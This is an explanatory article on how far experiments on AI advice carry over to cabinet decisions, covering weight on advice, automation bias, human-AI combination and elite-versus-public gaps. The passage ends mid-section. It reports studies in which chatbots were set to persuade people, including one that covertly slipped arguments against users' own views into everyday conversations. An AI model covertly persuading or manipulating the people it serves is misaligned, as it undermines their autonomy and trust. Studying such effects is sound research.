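# Whether laboratory findings on AI advice transfer to cabinet-level decisions

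## What an advice experiment measures and what a cabinet decides

Research on AI advice examines how people change a judgement after a computer system recommends an answer. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a volunteer makes an estimate on a screen, sees a recommendation labelled "AI", and then answers again. Cabinet-level decisions are choices that a head of government, a minister or a whole cabinet makes and is politically accountable for, such as whether to raise a tax or send troops abroad. In both cases someone receives advice and decides what to do with it, but the two have little else in common, and how far the experimental results apply to cabinets is an open question. This is a question of external validity, the extent to which a result from one setting holds for other people, treatments, outcomes and settings.

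Governments now have a practical reason to ask whether laboratory findings on AI advice apply to them. Anyone who writes rules on the use of AI in government has to guess how officials and ministers will react to its advice, and the experiments are the obvious place to look. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that an AI system would join its cabinet as an advisory member. Elsewhere AI mostly reaches ministers through their staff. In November 2026 Downing Street said that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft speech before the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, addressed Welsh Labour, but that the suggestions were not used (EconoTimes, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*, 2026). A few weeks earlier Britain's AI minister had ordered changes to guidance that urged civil servants to limit their use of AI (Koopman, *AI minister updates guidance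 after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*, 2026). Irish departments let officials use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or journalists (Hosford, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*, 2026). An Irish Cabinet committee was also due to discuss a paper on using AI to improve public services and cut waiting times (The Irish Times, *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told*, 2026).

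### One round of an advice experiment

Psychologists call the standard design the judge-advisor system. The "judge" is the participant who decides, and the "advisor" is the person or system that supplies the recommendation. Typical tasks include guessing the year the Suez Canal opened, the price of a backpack from a list of its features, or a person's weight from a photograph, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. The advisors were originally other people. Later researchers replaced them with AI and kept the rest of the design.

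Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, used a version that is unusually close to government work. Their 69 participants, who took part as a university course assignment, played city managers. In one task, they had to forecast how many applications a municipal grant programme would attract, using information about earlier programmes. They entered a first forecast and a confidence rating, then saw a number labelled as coming from the city's own decision-support system, an outside AI assistant or a human expert. They then entered a final forecast. The platform scored both forecasts against an outcome the researchers had fixed beforehand, with the first worth a quarter of the points and the final one three quarters.

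The researchers in this experiment wrote every recommendation in advance to control its content, so no AI gave advice. Over the first eight scored rounds, the participants' average error fell from 69.4 in their first forecasts to 45.6 in their final forecasts.

Other experiments use yes-or-no answers instead of numbers. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction, rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and predicted again. The researchers checked that participants had read the explanation by having them pick out the features the AI had highlighted.

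### Weight on advice

For numerical tasks the usual measure is the weight on advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person moves after seeing the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first forecasts 400 grant applications, the AI recommends 500, and the participant's final forecast is 440. The participant has moved 40% of the way to the AI's figure, so the weight of advice is 0.4. The weight is 0 if the participant ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it outright. A weight of 0.5 averages the two estimates, which is sensible when they are independent and equally good. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found a lower average weight of 0.39.

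The measure has weaknesses that matter more for politicians than for students guessing distances. An average of 0.4 can mean that everyone moves two fifths of the way towards the advice, or that two people in five adopt it fully and the other three ignore it. In a cabinet, the second pattern would make the result depend on which minister held the post. Researchers also usually record moves away from the advice as zero. Bailey and colleagues point out that this biases the averages towards finding that people take advice. A minister who rejected an option because a machine had proposed it would be recorded as having ignored the advice.

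The ranking of advisors can depend on how the weight given to their advice is calculated. When Liu and Sinchaisri averaged the weights person by person, the city's AI system had the least influence at 0.38, followed by the outside AI assistant at 0.41 and the human expert at 0.44. They then fitted one weight per source across all rounds, which gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. The city's system rose to first place at 0.65, and the other two were both at 0.55. The margins of error are wide enough (0.42 to 0.79 for the city's system, 0.37 to 0.71 for the expert) that the three may not differ, so a single study of this size cannot settle whether people prefer human or machine advice.

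### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

Weight on advice measures how far a person's judgment moved toward the advice. To tell whether moving was wise, the researcher needs to know the right answer. Automation bias means following a machine's recommendation when it is wrong. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a correct recommendation from a machine, or preferring a human source that is equally good.

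*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment built around two errors, automation bias and algorithm aversion. Military cadets and members of the public identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In a design like this, a person who gives up a correct identification because the algorithm disagrees shows automation bias, and one who keeps a wrong identification despite correct advice from the algorithm shows aversion. Someone with well-judged trust does neither. Automation bias also includes failing to act because the system raised no alarm.

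Rejecting correct advice and following wrong advice can both be grave errors. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew overrode a combat system that had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. They also cite earlier research showing that people follow more wrong advice from automation whose accuracy is constant than from automation whose accuracy varies. Users stop checking a system they find reliable, which is a problem for anyone buying better systems.

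According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength and duration of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether users are accountable. All three differ between a laboratory and a cabinet room.

### From submission to collective approval

Suppose now that the grant programme goes to a national government. Nobody asks the minister to forecast the number of applications. The minister has to decide whether the programme should exist, who should qualify, and what to cut in order to pay for it. In a British-style parliamentary system the decision goes roughly like this:

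1. Officials draft a submission, a short paper that sets out the problem, the options, the costs and a recommendation. An AI forecast of applications would most likely enter here, as one line in the costings.
2. Senior officials, lawyers and finance staff revise the draft. The minister's private office decides when the paper goes in and what covering note goes on top. Political advisers add their own view.
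3. The minister picks an option, sends the paper back with questions, or lets it lie.
4. If the choice costs money or touches other departments, the minister seeks the agreement of colleagues. The finance ministry objects, other ministers bargain, and the proposal changes.
5. A cabinet committee or the full cabinet settles the matter, normally when the chair sums up the discussion, without a vote. Every minister then has to defend the outcome in public, whatever they argued in private.

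Under a presidential constitution the last stage looks different, because the president may consult the cabinet but can decide alone.

A weight on advice cannot be computed for this minister. There is no first estimate, since ministers seldom write down a view before they open the paper, and the AI's contribution has been merged into the officials' recommendation. The minister is also choosing between unlike options, and Bailey and colleagues left such decisions out of their meta-analysis. They also excluded results from groups and pairs, which is reasonable for their purpose but leaves out the collective part of cabinet government. In 111 of their 129 samples, judge and advisor interacted only through a computer.

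Cabinet decisions also lack a known right answer. GSSR's *From Laboratories to Language Models* notes that national security analysts cannot "rerun alternative histories". If China caught up in semiconductors, for instance, nobody could observe how fast it would have done so without American export controls. Strictly, then, no one can score a minister for automation bias on a whole decision, but parts of it can be checked. When a policy invites applications, the government will know a year later how many people applied, and could compare that figure with the AI's forecast and the number the minister relied on.

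Six differences between the two situations could each change a laboratory result.

| Difference | Typical advice experiment | Cabinet-level decision |
|---|---|---|
| People | Students, members of the public, sometimes professionals | Elected politicians and the people they appoint |
| Stakes | Points, course credit or a small payment | Public money, lives, the survival of a government |
| Incentives | Be accurate | Be right, but also win votes and keep colleagues on side |
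| Filtering | The advice goes straight to the participant | Officials and advisers select and rewrite it |
| Secrecy | Researchers record every answer | Papers may stay closed for decades |
| Accountability | Anonymous answers without consequences | Parliament, press and voters can blame a named person |

### Four ways for a result to fail to travel

The political scientists Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman divide external validity into four parts: people, treatments, outcomes and settings. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) builds on that division. The entries in the table above fit the four parts fairly well.

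Most participants in these experiments are students or members of the public, which is a familiar reason to doubt that the findings transfer to cabinets. Researchers sometimes recruit an elite sample, meaning subjects who hold or have held senior political, official or military posts.

The treatment in an advice experiment is the advice itself, which reaches participants more reliably than it reaches ministers. Participants usually get the recommendation whether they want it or not. In some later rounds of their experiment, Liu and Sinchaisri made participants type a code within a few seconds to see what the outside AI assistant recommended. Participants obtained the advice in 50.7% of rounds with a four-character code and in 24.6% with a ten-character code, so a small added obstacle roughly halved their exposure. Advice to a minister has to get past several people, none of whom will check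 that the minister has read the explanation.

An experiment's outcome differs from a cabinet's because entering a number on a screen commits nobody to anything. This is especially true of survey experiments, in which respondents randomly receive different versions of a scenario and make hypothetical choices. Researchers often ask respondents to answer as if they were policymakers. In *Bringing the Public Back In*, a draft conference paper on foreign policy surveys, Hall reports the objection that this instruction is itself an experimental manipulation, because people who imagine themselves in someone else's position think more abstractly and exaggerate their own biases. The students playing city managers received a similar instruction.

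Settings cover whatever is the same for every participant. If no participant has to face voters, comparing participants cannot show the effect of facing voters.

An experiment can look realistic without being valid. Hall distinguishes external validity from ecological validity, which is how closely the research environment resembles the situation it stands for. Resemblance can still matter a good deal. In one of Hall's examples, a researcher repeated a well-known experiment on audience costs, the approval that leaders lose when they make a threat and then back down. With Barack Obama in place of an invented Democratic president, the cost shrank by 14 points and the researcher no longer found the effect. Respondents already had opinions about Obama, as ministers do about nearly everything they are asked to decide.

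How much such gaps matter depends on whether someone needs to know the direction of an effect or its size. An official deciding whether to warn ministers about over-reliance on AI only needs to know that people tend to follow wrong machine advice. That finding transfers as long as nothing in the new setting reverses the effect. An official setting the accuracy a forecasting tool must reach before ministers may see it needs the size of the effect, because the threshold has to balance the gain from good advice against the harm from bad advice. The size transfers only if all four parts match, or if there is a defensible correction for each one that does not.

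Researchers can make the weaker claim more plausible by varying the conditions. If an effect has the same direction among students and officials, and with small and large rewards, it will probably have that direction for a group somewhere in between. But a cabinet in a crisis faces higher stakes than any experimenter can offer.

### Reweighting, and where it breaks down

When only the mix of people differs, there is a standard correction. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the example of a trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to use in New York, where the population is older. The method is to take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and average these effects using New York's age distribution. In general terms:

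effect in the target = sum over all types of person of (effect for that type × that type's share of the target)

In a hypothetical experiment, AI advice improves novices' forecasts by 10 points and experts' forecasts by 2. If 80% of the participants are novices and 20% are experts, the average gain is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points. A body made up only of experts would gain 2 points, so using the experiment's average to estimate its benefit would overstate it more than fourfold.

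The correction assumes that each type of person responds the same way in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim show that this assumption can easily fail when types are defined by the wrong trait. Suppose age shapes the response, but researchers have recorded only language skill, which tends to go with age. If New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier than Angelenos, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same score will probably differ in age and therefore respond differently. Matching ministers to students by their scores on a quiz about AI would run the same risk, because two people with equal scores may have had very different careers, and those careers may be what shapes their response to advice.

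The problem is worse when the experiment includes nobody like the target population. If the invented experiment had no experts, the measured gain would be 10. *Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) shows that the resulting error equals the share of the target population that the experiment left out, multiplied by the gap between that group's effect and everyone else's. The error is 1.6 points (0.2 × 8) for the original mixed population and 8 points (1 × 8) for a body of experts. Calculating it requires the experts' effect, which this experiment did not measure, and the novices' data would not reveal whether the gap is 8, 1 or 20.

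Huang examines a cash grant programme for young adults in northern Uganda. Recipients did 337 more hours of vocational training than the comparison group. Reweighting the sample by age, gender, education and assets to resemble the rest of the region cut that gain to 207 hours. It cut the gain in earnings from 14,000 to 7,220 shillings, with a standard error of 7,140, so even the direction of the effect became doubtful. The correction was also incomplete, because everyone in the experiment had applied and passed a screening. People without the initiative to apply were absent, and more data on the participants could not correct for that. Huang calculates that the training gain would vanish if such people made up 37% of the region and their absence accounted for 37% of the variation in effects. For earnings, both figures are 18%. Ministers have passed a harsher screening, since they stood for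 office, won, and persuaded a leader to appoint them, so close to 100% of the ministerial population is absent from an experiment on undergraduates.

There is evidence that such selection can matter a great deal. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave an AI model a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges and to students. One version of the case portrayed the defendant sympathetically, which was legally irrelevant. This influenced the judges but not the students. The experiment with judges and students did not test AI advice, and 31 judges is a small sample, but reweighting the students' results to predict the judges' would have wrongly predicted no effect.

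Even with the right participants, an experiment would still have to account for differences in setting. Boyarsky and colleagues show that recruiting more participants at the same sites makes each site's result more precise but adds no new comparison between settings. In their main application, trials of small loans in six countries yield at most five independent comparisons for nine features of the lending environment, so at least four combinations of those features remain undetermined no matter how many borrowers take part.

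Their smallest example can be restated for a cabinet. Suppose one advice experiment has low stakes and private answers, another has high stakes and public answers, and the effect is 1.2 points larger in the second. Ministers settling a crisis behind closed doors face high stakes in private, a combination neither experiment tested. The stakes could account for the whole difference, or the publicity could, or the two could have larger influences in opposite directions, so the effect on the ministers could be almost any size. If the researchers assume that neither feature alone can shift the effect by more than 1 point, the effect on the ministers must be between 0.2 and 1 point larger than in the low-stakes experiment. Narrowing that range would take a stronger assumption or a third experiment with high stakes and private answers.

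## What experiments on AI advice have found

### Moving part of the way

People who receive advice from an AI usually move towards it but stop well short of it. One of the clearest measurements comes from a pension experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The task was closer to a minister's than guessing a number is, because participants had to divide a fixed sum among competing uses and no single division was correct. The participants were 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who choose the investments in their own workplace pensions. In spring 2024, each spread a hypothetical balance over eleven products, saw a portfolio recommended by an AI, and could then revise their own. They received a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won (about $22 at most), based on a simulation of their final portfolio.

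Choi and colleagues randomly assigned participants one of two recommended portfolios. GPT-4 Turbo had produced an aggressive one with 60% in high-risk products, and GPT-4o, using the same table of returns and risks, had produced a conservative one with 20%. Participants knew only that an AI had drawn up the portfolio they saw. The researchers then measured pass-through, which is the difference between the two groups' final choices as a share of the difference between the two recommendations. For high-risk products, the recommendations differed by 40 percentage points and the groups' final portfolios differed by 13.7 points, after adjustment for where the groups had started, giving a pass-through of about 34%.

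To cover all eleven products at once, the researchers gave every portfolio a position on a line between the two recommendations:

position of p = (A − C) · (p − C) / ‖A − C‖²

A, C and p are the lists of percentages in the aggressive portfolio, the conservative portfolio and the participant's own. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and the denominator is the squared distance between the two recommendations. Copying the conservative portfolio would give a score of 0, and copying the aggressive one would give 1. Pass-through is the gap between the two groups' average final positions, again adjusted for their starting points. It was 0.368 (95% confidence interval 0.303 to 0.433).

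Pass-through may suit the study of cabinets better than weight on advice because it doesn't require a first estimate, which ministers seldom give. It compares the final choices of groups that received different advice. First portfolios made the Korean estimate more precise but were not essential to it. But pass-through is hard to measure in a cabinet because the method needs many people facing the same choice with randomly assigned advice, and a country has only one finance minister.

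Choi and colleagues had recorded participants' first portfolios, so they could also calculate the weight on advice. It averaged 0.41, close to the 0.39 in the wider literature on advice-taking. While 19% of participants changed nothing, the other 81% moved about half of the way to the advice (0.51). A short written rationale for the portfolio had no detectable effect on pass-through. The description of the advisor seems to matter more. Bailey and colleagues found that people moved 32% of the way when the description suggested a poor advisor, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested a good one.

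People may follow AI advice less when they are confident in their own plan. In the Korean experiment, 27% of participants believed their first portfolio was both safer and more profitable than the AI's, and only 3% were right. Those who wrongly believed it moved 14% of the way to the AI's recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. The researchers asked about this belief after the decision, so some participants may have adopted it to justify ignoring the advice.

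Two AI models given identical data recommended very different levels of risk. Over a third of that difference carried through to people's portfolios, with no detectable improvement in the return they got for the risk they took. This may be the more awkward result for governments, because a ministry that changed its AI supplier could similarly change how much risk it takes without anyone intending it.

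### The person, the AI and the pair

Moving part of the way towards an AI's advice is sensible if the person and the AI are equally good, but wastes some of the better judgement when one is clearly better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older predictive systems. People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

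Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their review in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for new studies and extract the results. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none of them in the earlier review. As of October 2026, the gain from combining people with AI was 0.53 over people alone. The loss was 0.35 against the better of people alone and AI alone, though this figure rests on only 171 results because few experimenters test the AI by itself. The earlier pattern therefore also holds for generative AI, but results differ so much between studies that the average is a poor predictor for any particular use.

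Two examples in the 2024 review suggest where the loss comes from. In both, the same experimenters gave people an AI that was 73% accurate. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. For classifying birds, people were correct 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. Across their whole sample, human-AI pairs did better than either alone when the human was stronger (g = 0.46) and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

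In over 95% of the systems in that review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice, which is also how governments say they intend to use AI. The 2026 update found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. A government could divide work this way by using AI to forecast applications to a grant programme and leaving ministers to decide whether to run it, rather than asking them to adjust the forecast.

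People working with a stronger AI can still do better than the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4o alone answered 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. The paper attributes this to users who drew information out of the AI and checked it for errors. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reexamined the studies in the 2024 review and found that participants typically took part in a single session, which gave them little time to acquire such habits. A private office that used one system for years might learn its weaknesses, but only if it found out when the system had been wrong. In that case, laboratory experiments would overstate the loss from combining people with AI.

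### Who gains most

How good the person is compared with the AI is the factor that most consistently changes the size or direction of AI's effect in this literature. In the 2024 review, the gain over working alone rose to 0.74 where the AI was better than the person. The 2026 update has similar results, with the advantage concentrated in tasks that involve choosing between options. It also finds that crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, gain less from AI than other participants. Both comparisons are between different studies, so crowdworkers may simply have had different tasks or weaker incentives. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the crowdworker result as a hypothesis.

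Skill at a task is also separate from skill at working with an AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* estimated the two abilities separately for each participant. It found that GPT-4o raised performance by 24 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 16. On their own, GPT-4o scored 71% and Llama 39%, so most of the 32-point gap between the models disappeared when people used them.

Seniority is therefore a poor predictor of how much a politician would gain from AI advice. A finance minister with twenty years in the treasury might gain little from an AI's advice on tax and a good deal from its advice on fisheries, and might still be bad at questioning it on either subject.

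### Following wrong advice

People follow correct AI advice only somewhat more often than wrong advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on a low-confidence subset of questions, participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials, and participants followed 72% of its correct recommendations and 61% of its wrong ones. They were right 64% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Presenting the advice more richly did not help, because it made people more likely to follow the AI whether or not it was right.

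*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered questions about tiny visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so that participants would have no good reason to follow its advice. Participants could decline to answer. In the first experiment, they did so 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a later experiment that asked participants how sure they were, those who could consult the AI were more confident but less accurate. Their average confidence was 76 on a 100-point scale, against 30 for those who could not consult it, and they got 10% of answers right, against 28%.

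Participants did slightly better when they earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. When the researchers repeated these terms before every question, participants asked for advice 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%, still below the roughly 27% they achieved without AI. AI advice could similarly mislead a minister who would otherwise have said that the evidence was too thin to decide.

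People learn to distrust a bad advisor only if they find out how its advice turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a series of reasoning questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. For some participants the AI had always been right, and for others it had always been wrong. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable AI persuaded people 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, so people were no warier of the unreliable AI.

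Cabinets resemble the second condition because they seldom learn whether another choice would have gone better. Scoring the forecasts behind their decisions against what happened would give them some of the missing feedback.

These last two experiments show what people do when a system is wrong, but not how often real systems are wrong, because the researchers fixed the error rate. Kahn and colleagues tested the same tendency with military cadets in target identification.

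### Persuasion in and out of conversation

Policy advice usually comes with arguments, not just a number, and AI is good at making arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

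AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than members of the public did, 4.6 points further than elite debaters (four of them world champions) and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them only narrowed the gap. The debaters wrote about 54 words a message, compared with the AI's 294. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's opinions moved, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones.

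In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on another subject, talking to the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, and talking to a professional canvasser raised them by 6.6%. The AI's effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on new donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

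All of these people had agreed to talk with someone trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested an AI that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. They paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use a chatbot they had built, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot slipped in arguments against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

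The eight covert weeks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved it by 0.36. If the proposal had gone to a vote, these shifts would have moved the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate has a confidence interval of −1.6 to 3.7.

Part of the explanation is that the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. This does not explain everything, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068. The covert messages were also short, with a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

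Timing may also explain some of the tenfold gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation straight after it ended, when Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests such effects are largest. Among users whose chatbot had an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099. This comparison is less reliable because users' own behaviour determined who was in that group, but it suggests that covert effects also fade.

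Recognising the attempt to persuade them did not protect users much. They rated the open chatbot as far more obviously trying to persuade them than the comparison group rated theirs, but their opinions still shifted. A minister who asks an AI to make the best case for an option is in much the same position. The covert condition is closer to officials using a slanted AI for routine drafting. On this evidence, the slant would have a small effect on each official's opinions, but Velez and colleagues did not test its effect on the documents officials produce.

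### Rating advice and acting on it

Many surveys ask people what they think of AI advice without requiring them to use it, and so can miss a preference for human advice. *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, a meta-analysis by Jin, Yang, Freling and Janakiraman in the Journal of Public Policy & Marketing's *Generative AI* issue, separated studies in which people judged advice as bystanders from studies in which they had to decide whether to accept it. Bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI advice, while those who had to decide preferred human advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* gives the example of people who rate a health plan from an AI as highly as one from a human but are more likely to adopt the human's.

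The preference for humans weakened when the decision felt remote or had little personal relevance. Ministers are closely involved in their own decisions, so a survey in which officials rate AI-written briefings would probably overstate how acceptable AI advice would be in use.

Newer experiments make it less clear which kind of advisor people prefer, though they support keeping the two measures separate. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with an AI, with another person or not at all. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisor, but donated about the same amount in all three conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI did change donations, but they had instructed it to raise money. In Jones and colleagues' final experiment, participants did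 have to choose an answer, and they followed AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65% of the time.

These conflicts may partly reflect when the studies were done and how they were worded. *Not all AI is created equal*, a meta-analysis of 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades, finds a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21, again in standard deviations). It describes the aversion as changing quickly and often caused by how researchers study it. People react worst to robots and less badly to an "assistant" or an "algorithm". Whether people prefer human advice is therefore one of the least settled questions in this research, and the findings are a poor basis for predicting what a particular cabinet would do.

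### What ages and what may last

By December 2026, there were stronger models than any AI system named in these experiments. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023 and GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B from 2024, and most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis did not use generative AI. How much this matters depends on whether a finding concerns the quality of the advice or people's response to it.

The quality of AI answers can change within months. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, these newer models all failed the hardest question but frequently got the others right. In a 2025 study of persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive models and prompts also produced less accurate claims. But in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message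 as theirs had on average, and 95.7% of them passed the accuracy threshold. This is only one model, but it shows that a chatbot can be persuasive and still accurate.

People's responses to advice probably change more slowly. Before generative AI existed, people moved about two fifths of the way towards the advice they received, and the Korean employees did the same. But people give more weight to advisors with a reputation for accuracy, so they may gradually give more weight to advice from better models.

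Figures from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* can be used to estimate what would happen if an AI improved but people responded to its advice as before. Suppose the AI's accuracy rose from 75% to 95%, and people still rejected 28% of its correct advice and followed 61% of its wrong advice. They would follow wrong advice in about 3% of all decisions instead of 15%, and their own accuracy would rise from 64% to about 71%. But they would be 24 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, up from 11. In practice, people would probably trust such a system more, which would narrow this gap but leave them less prepared for the remaining errors.

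### The findings

1. People move part of the way towards AI advice, commonly between a third and a half of the distance. This is mainly a finding about people and may last.
2. A person with AI usually does better than the person alone and worse than the better of the two. The size of both gaps depends on the model.
3. The gain depends on how good the person is at the task compared with the AI, and on how well the person works with it. As models improve, more people become the weaker party.
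4. People often follow wrong AI advice, and without feedback they do not learn to distrust an AI that is always wrong. Better models make the errors rarer without necessarily making people better at spotting them.
5. AI can change opinions substantially in an open conversation, more than skilled human persuaders can, but most of the effect fades within months. Brief covert arguments in everyday use have changed opinions very little.
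6. What people think of AI advice is a poor guide to whether they will follow it. Whether they prefer a human advisor varies with the study and the year.

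## Students, professionals and politicians as experimental subjects

Experiments on AI advice seldom recruit leaders, who are few and hard to reach. Political scientists have tested how much this matters by running the same experiment on both elites and the public. If the two groups respond alike, results from the public are a reasonable guide to elites. Few of these paired experiments involve AI, but they give some idea of how much a result depends on who takes part.

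### Kertzer's paired experiments

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 paired treatments from 26 studies in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). Each treatment was something the experimenters assigned at random, such as a newspaper opinion piece or a detail in a foreign policy scenario. The elites were current or former politicians, civil servants, military officers and people in similar posts. For each treatment, Kertzer calculated:

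gap = effect on elites − effect on the public

Suppose a general's endorsement raises support for a policy by 12 points among the public and by 5 points among members of parliament. The gap between the two effects is −7 points, regardless of the policy's initial popularity in each group. Kertzer looked at the size of this gap and ignored its sign.

The gap was statistically significant for 39 of the 162 treatments (24%). Running that many tests at the usual 5% level would produce about eight significant results by chance, even if elites and the public always responded identically. Kertzer therefore applied a correction that limits the share of false positives among the significant results, which left 19 significant gaps (11.7%). In the other 88% of treatments, the effects on elites and the public did not differ significantly.

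Guntermann and Lenz (2022) checked this result in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. They dropped 23 treatments that were placebos, had nothing to do with politics, or only tested whether participants had noticed the manipulation. That left the share of significant gaps at 12%. They then pooled similar treatments from the same study to make the comparisons more precise, and the share rose to 23.3% (21 of 90). Some real gaps had therefore probably gone undetected because the samples were small.

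They also found that most of the treatments had little effect on either group. Only 28 significantly affected the public and 30 the elites. Two groups that both ignore a message will look alike, which reveals little about how they would respond to a message that worked. The gap between the groups was significant for 43% of the treatments that significantly affected the public and 63% of those that significantly affected the elites. These percentages are probably too high, because choosing treatments with a large estimated effect in one group also selects cases where chance inflated the estimate.

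People commonly move between a third and a half of the way towards AI advice, so the better comparison is with experimental treatments that had an effect. Kertzer's reassuring 88% does not apply to those treatments.

Kertzer also compared opinions before any treatment, using surveys from 1975 to 2018 to match the foreign policy views of 5,741 elites with those of 20,479 members of the public. The correlation between the two groups' views ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 across years, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after adjustment for demographic differences. Guntermann and Lenz found a similar unadjusted correlation, 0.87, among untreated participants in the experiments.

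Much of the difference in opinion therefore comes from who the elites are, and reweighting can partly correct for this. But a high correlation only means that options popular with one group tend to be popular with the other, and there are important exceptions. In a 2021 study by Steven Rosenzweig, ordinary citizens expected voters to punish candidates who supported political violence, while elites thought that supporting it might, if anything, help.

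### What a small elite sample can detect

"Not significantly different" does not mean "the same", and the distinction matters most when one of the samples is small. Suppose an experimenter recruits 100 politicians and 1,000 citizens, gives AI advice to half of each group, and counts how many people choose the recommended option. There are 50 politicians and 500 citizens in each arm of the experiment. If roughly half of the people in every arm choose the option, the standard error of the gap is:

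√(0.25/50 + 0.25/50 + 0.25/500 + 0.25/500) = √0.011 ≈ 0.105

The standard error of the estimated gap is 10.5 percentage points, so the estimate has to exceed about 21 points (1.96 standard errors) to be significant at the 5% level. For the experiment to have an 80% chance of getting a significant result, the true gap has to be about 29 points (2.8 standard errors).

Few plausible gaps between citizens and politicians reach the 29 points needed for an 80% chance of detection. If the advice moved citizens by 20 points and had no effect on politicians, the experiment would miss the difference slightly more than half the time. It would miss a true gap of 10 points about 84% of the time. Correcting for many tests makes gaps even harder to detect. With 19 significant results out of 162, only p-values below about 0.006 count as significant under a correction set at 5%, and the gap needed rises from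 29 points to about 38.

In the table, the detectable gap shrinks as the elite sample grows. The calculations use 500 citizens in each arm and no correction for multiple tests.

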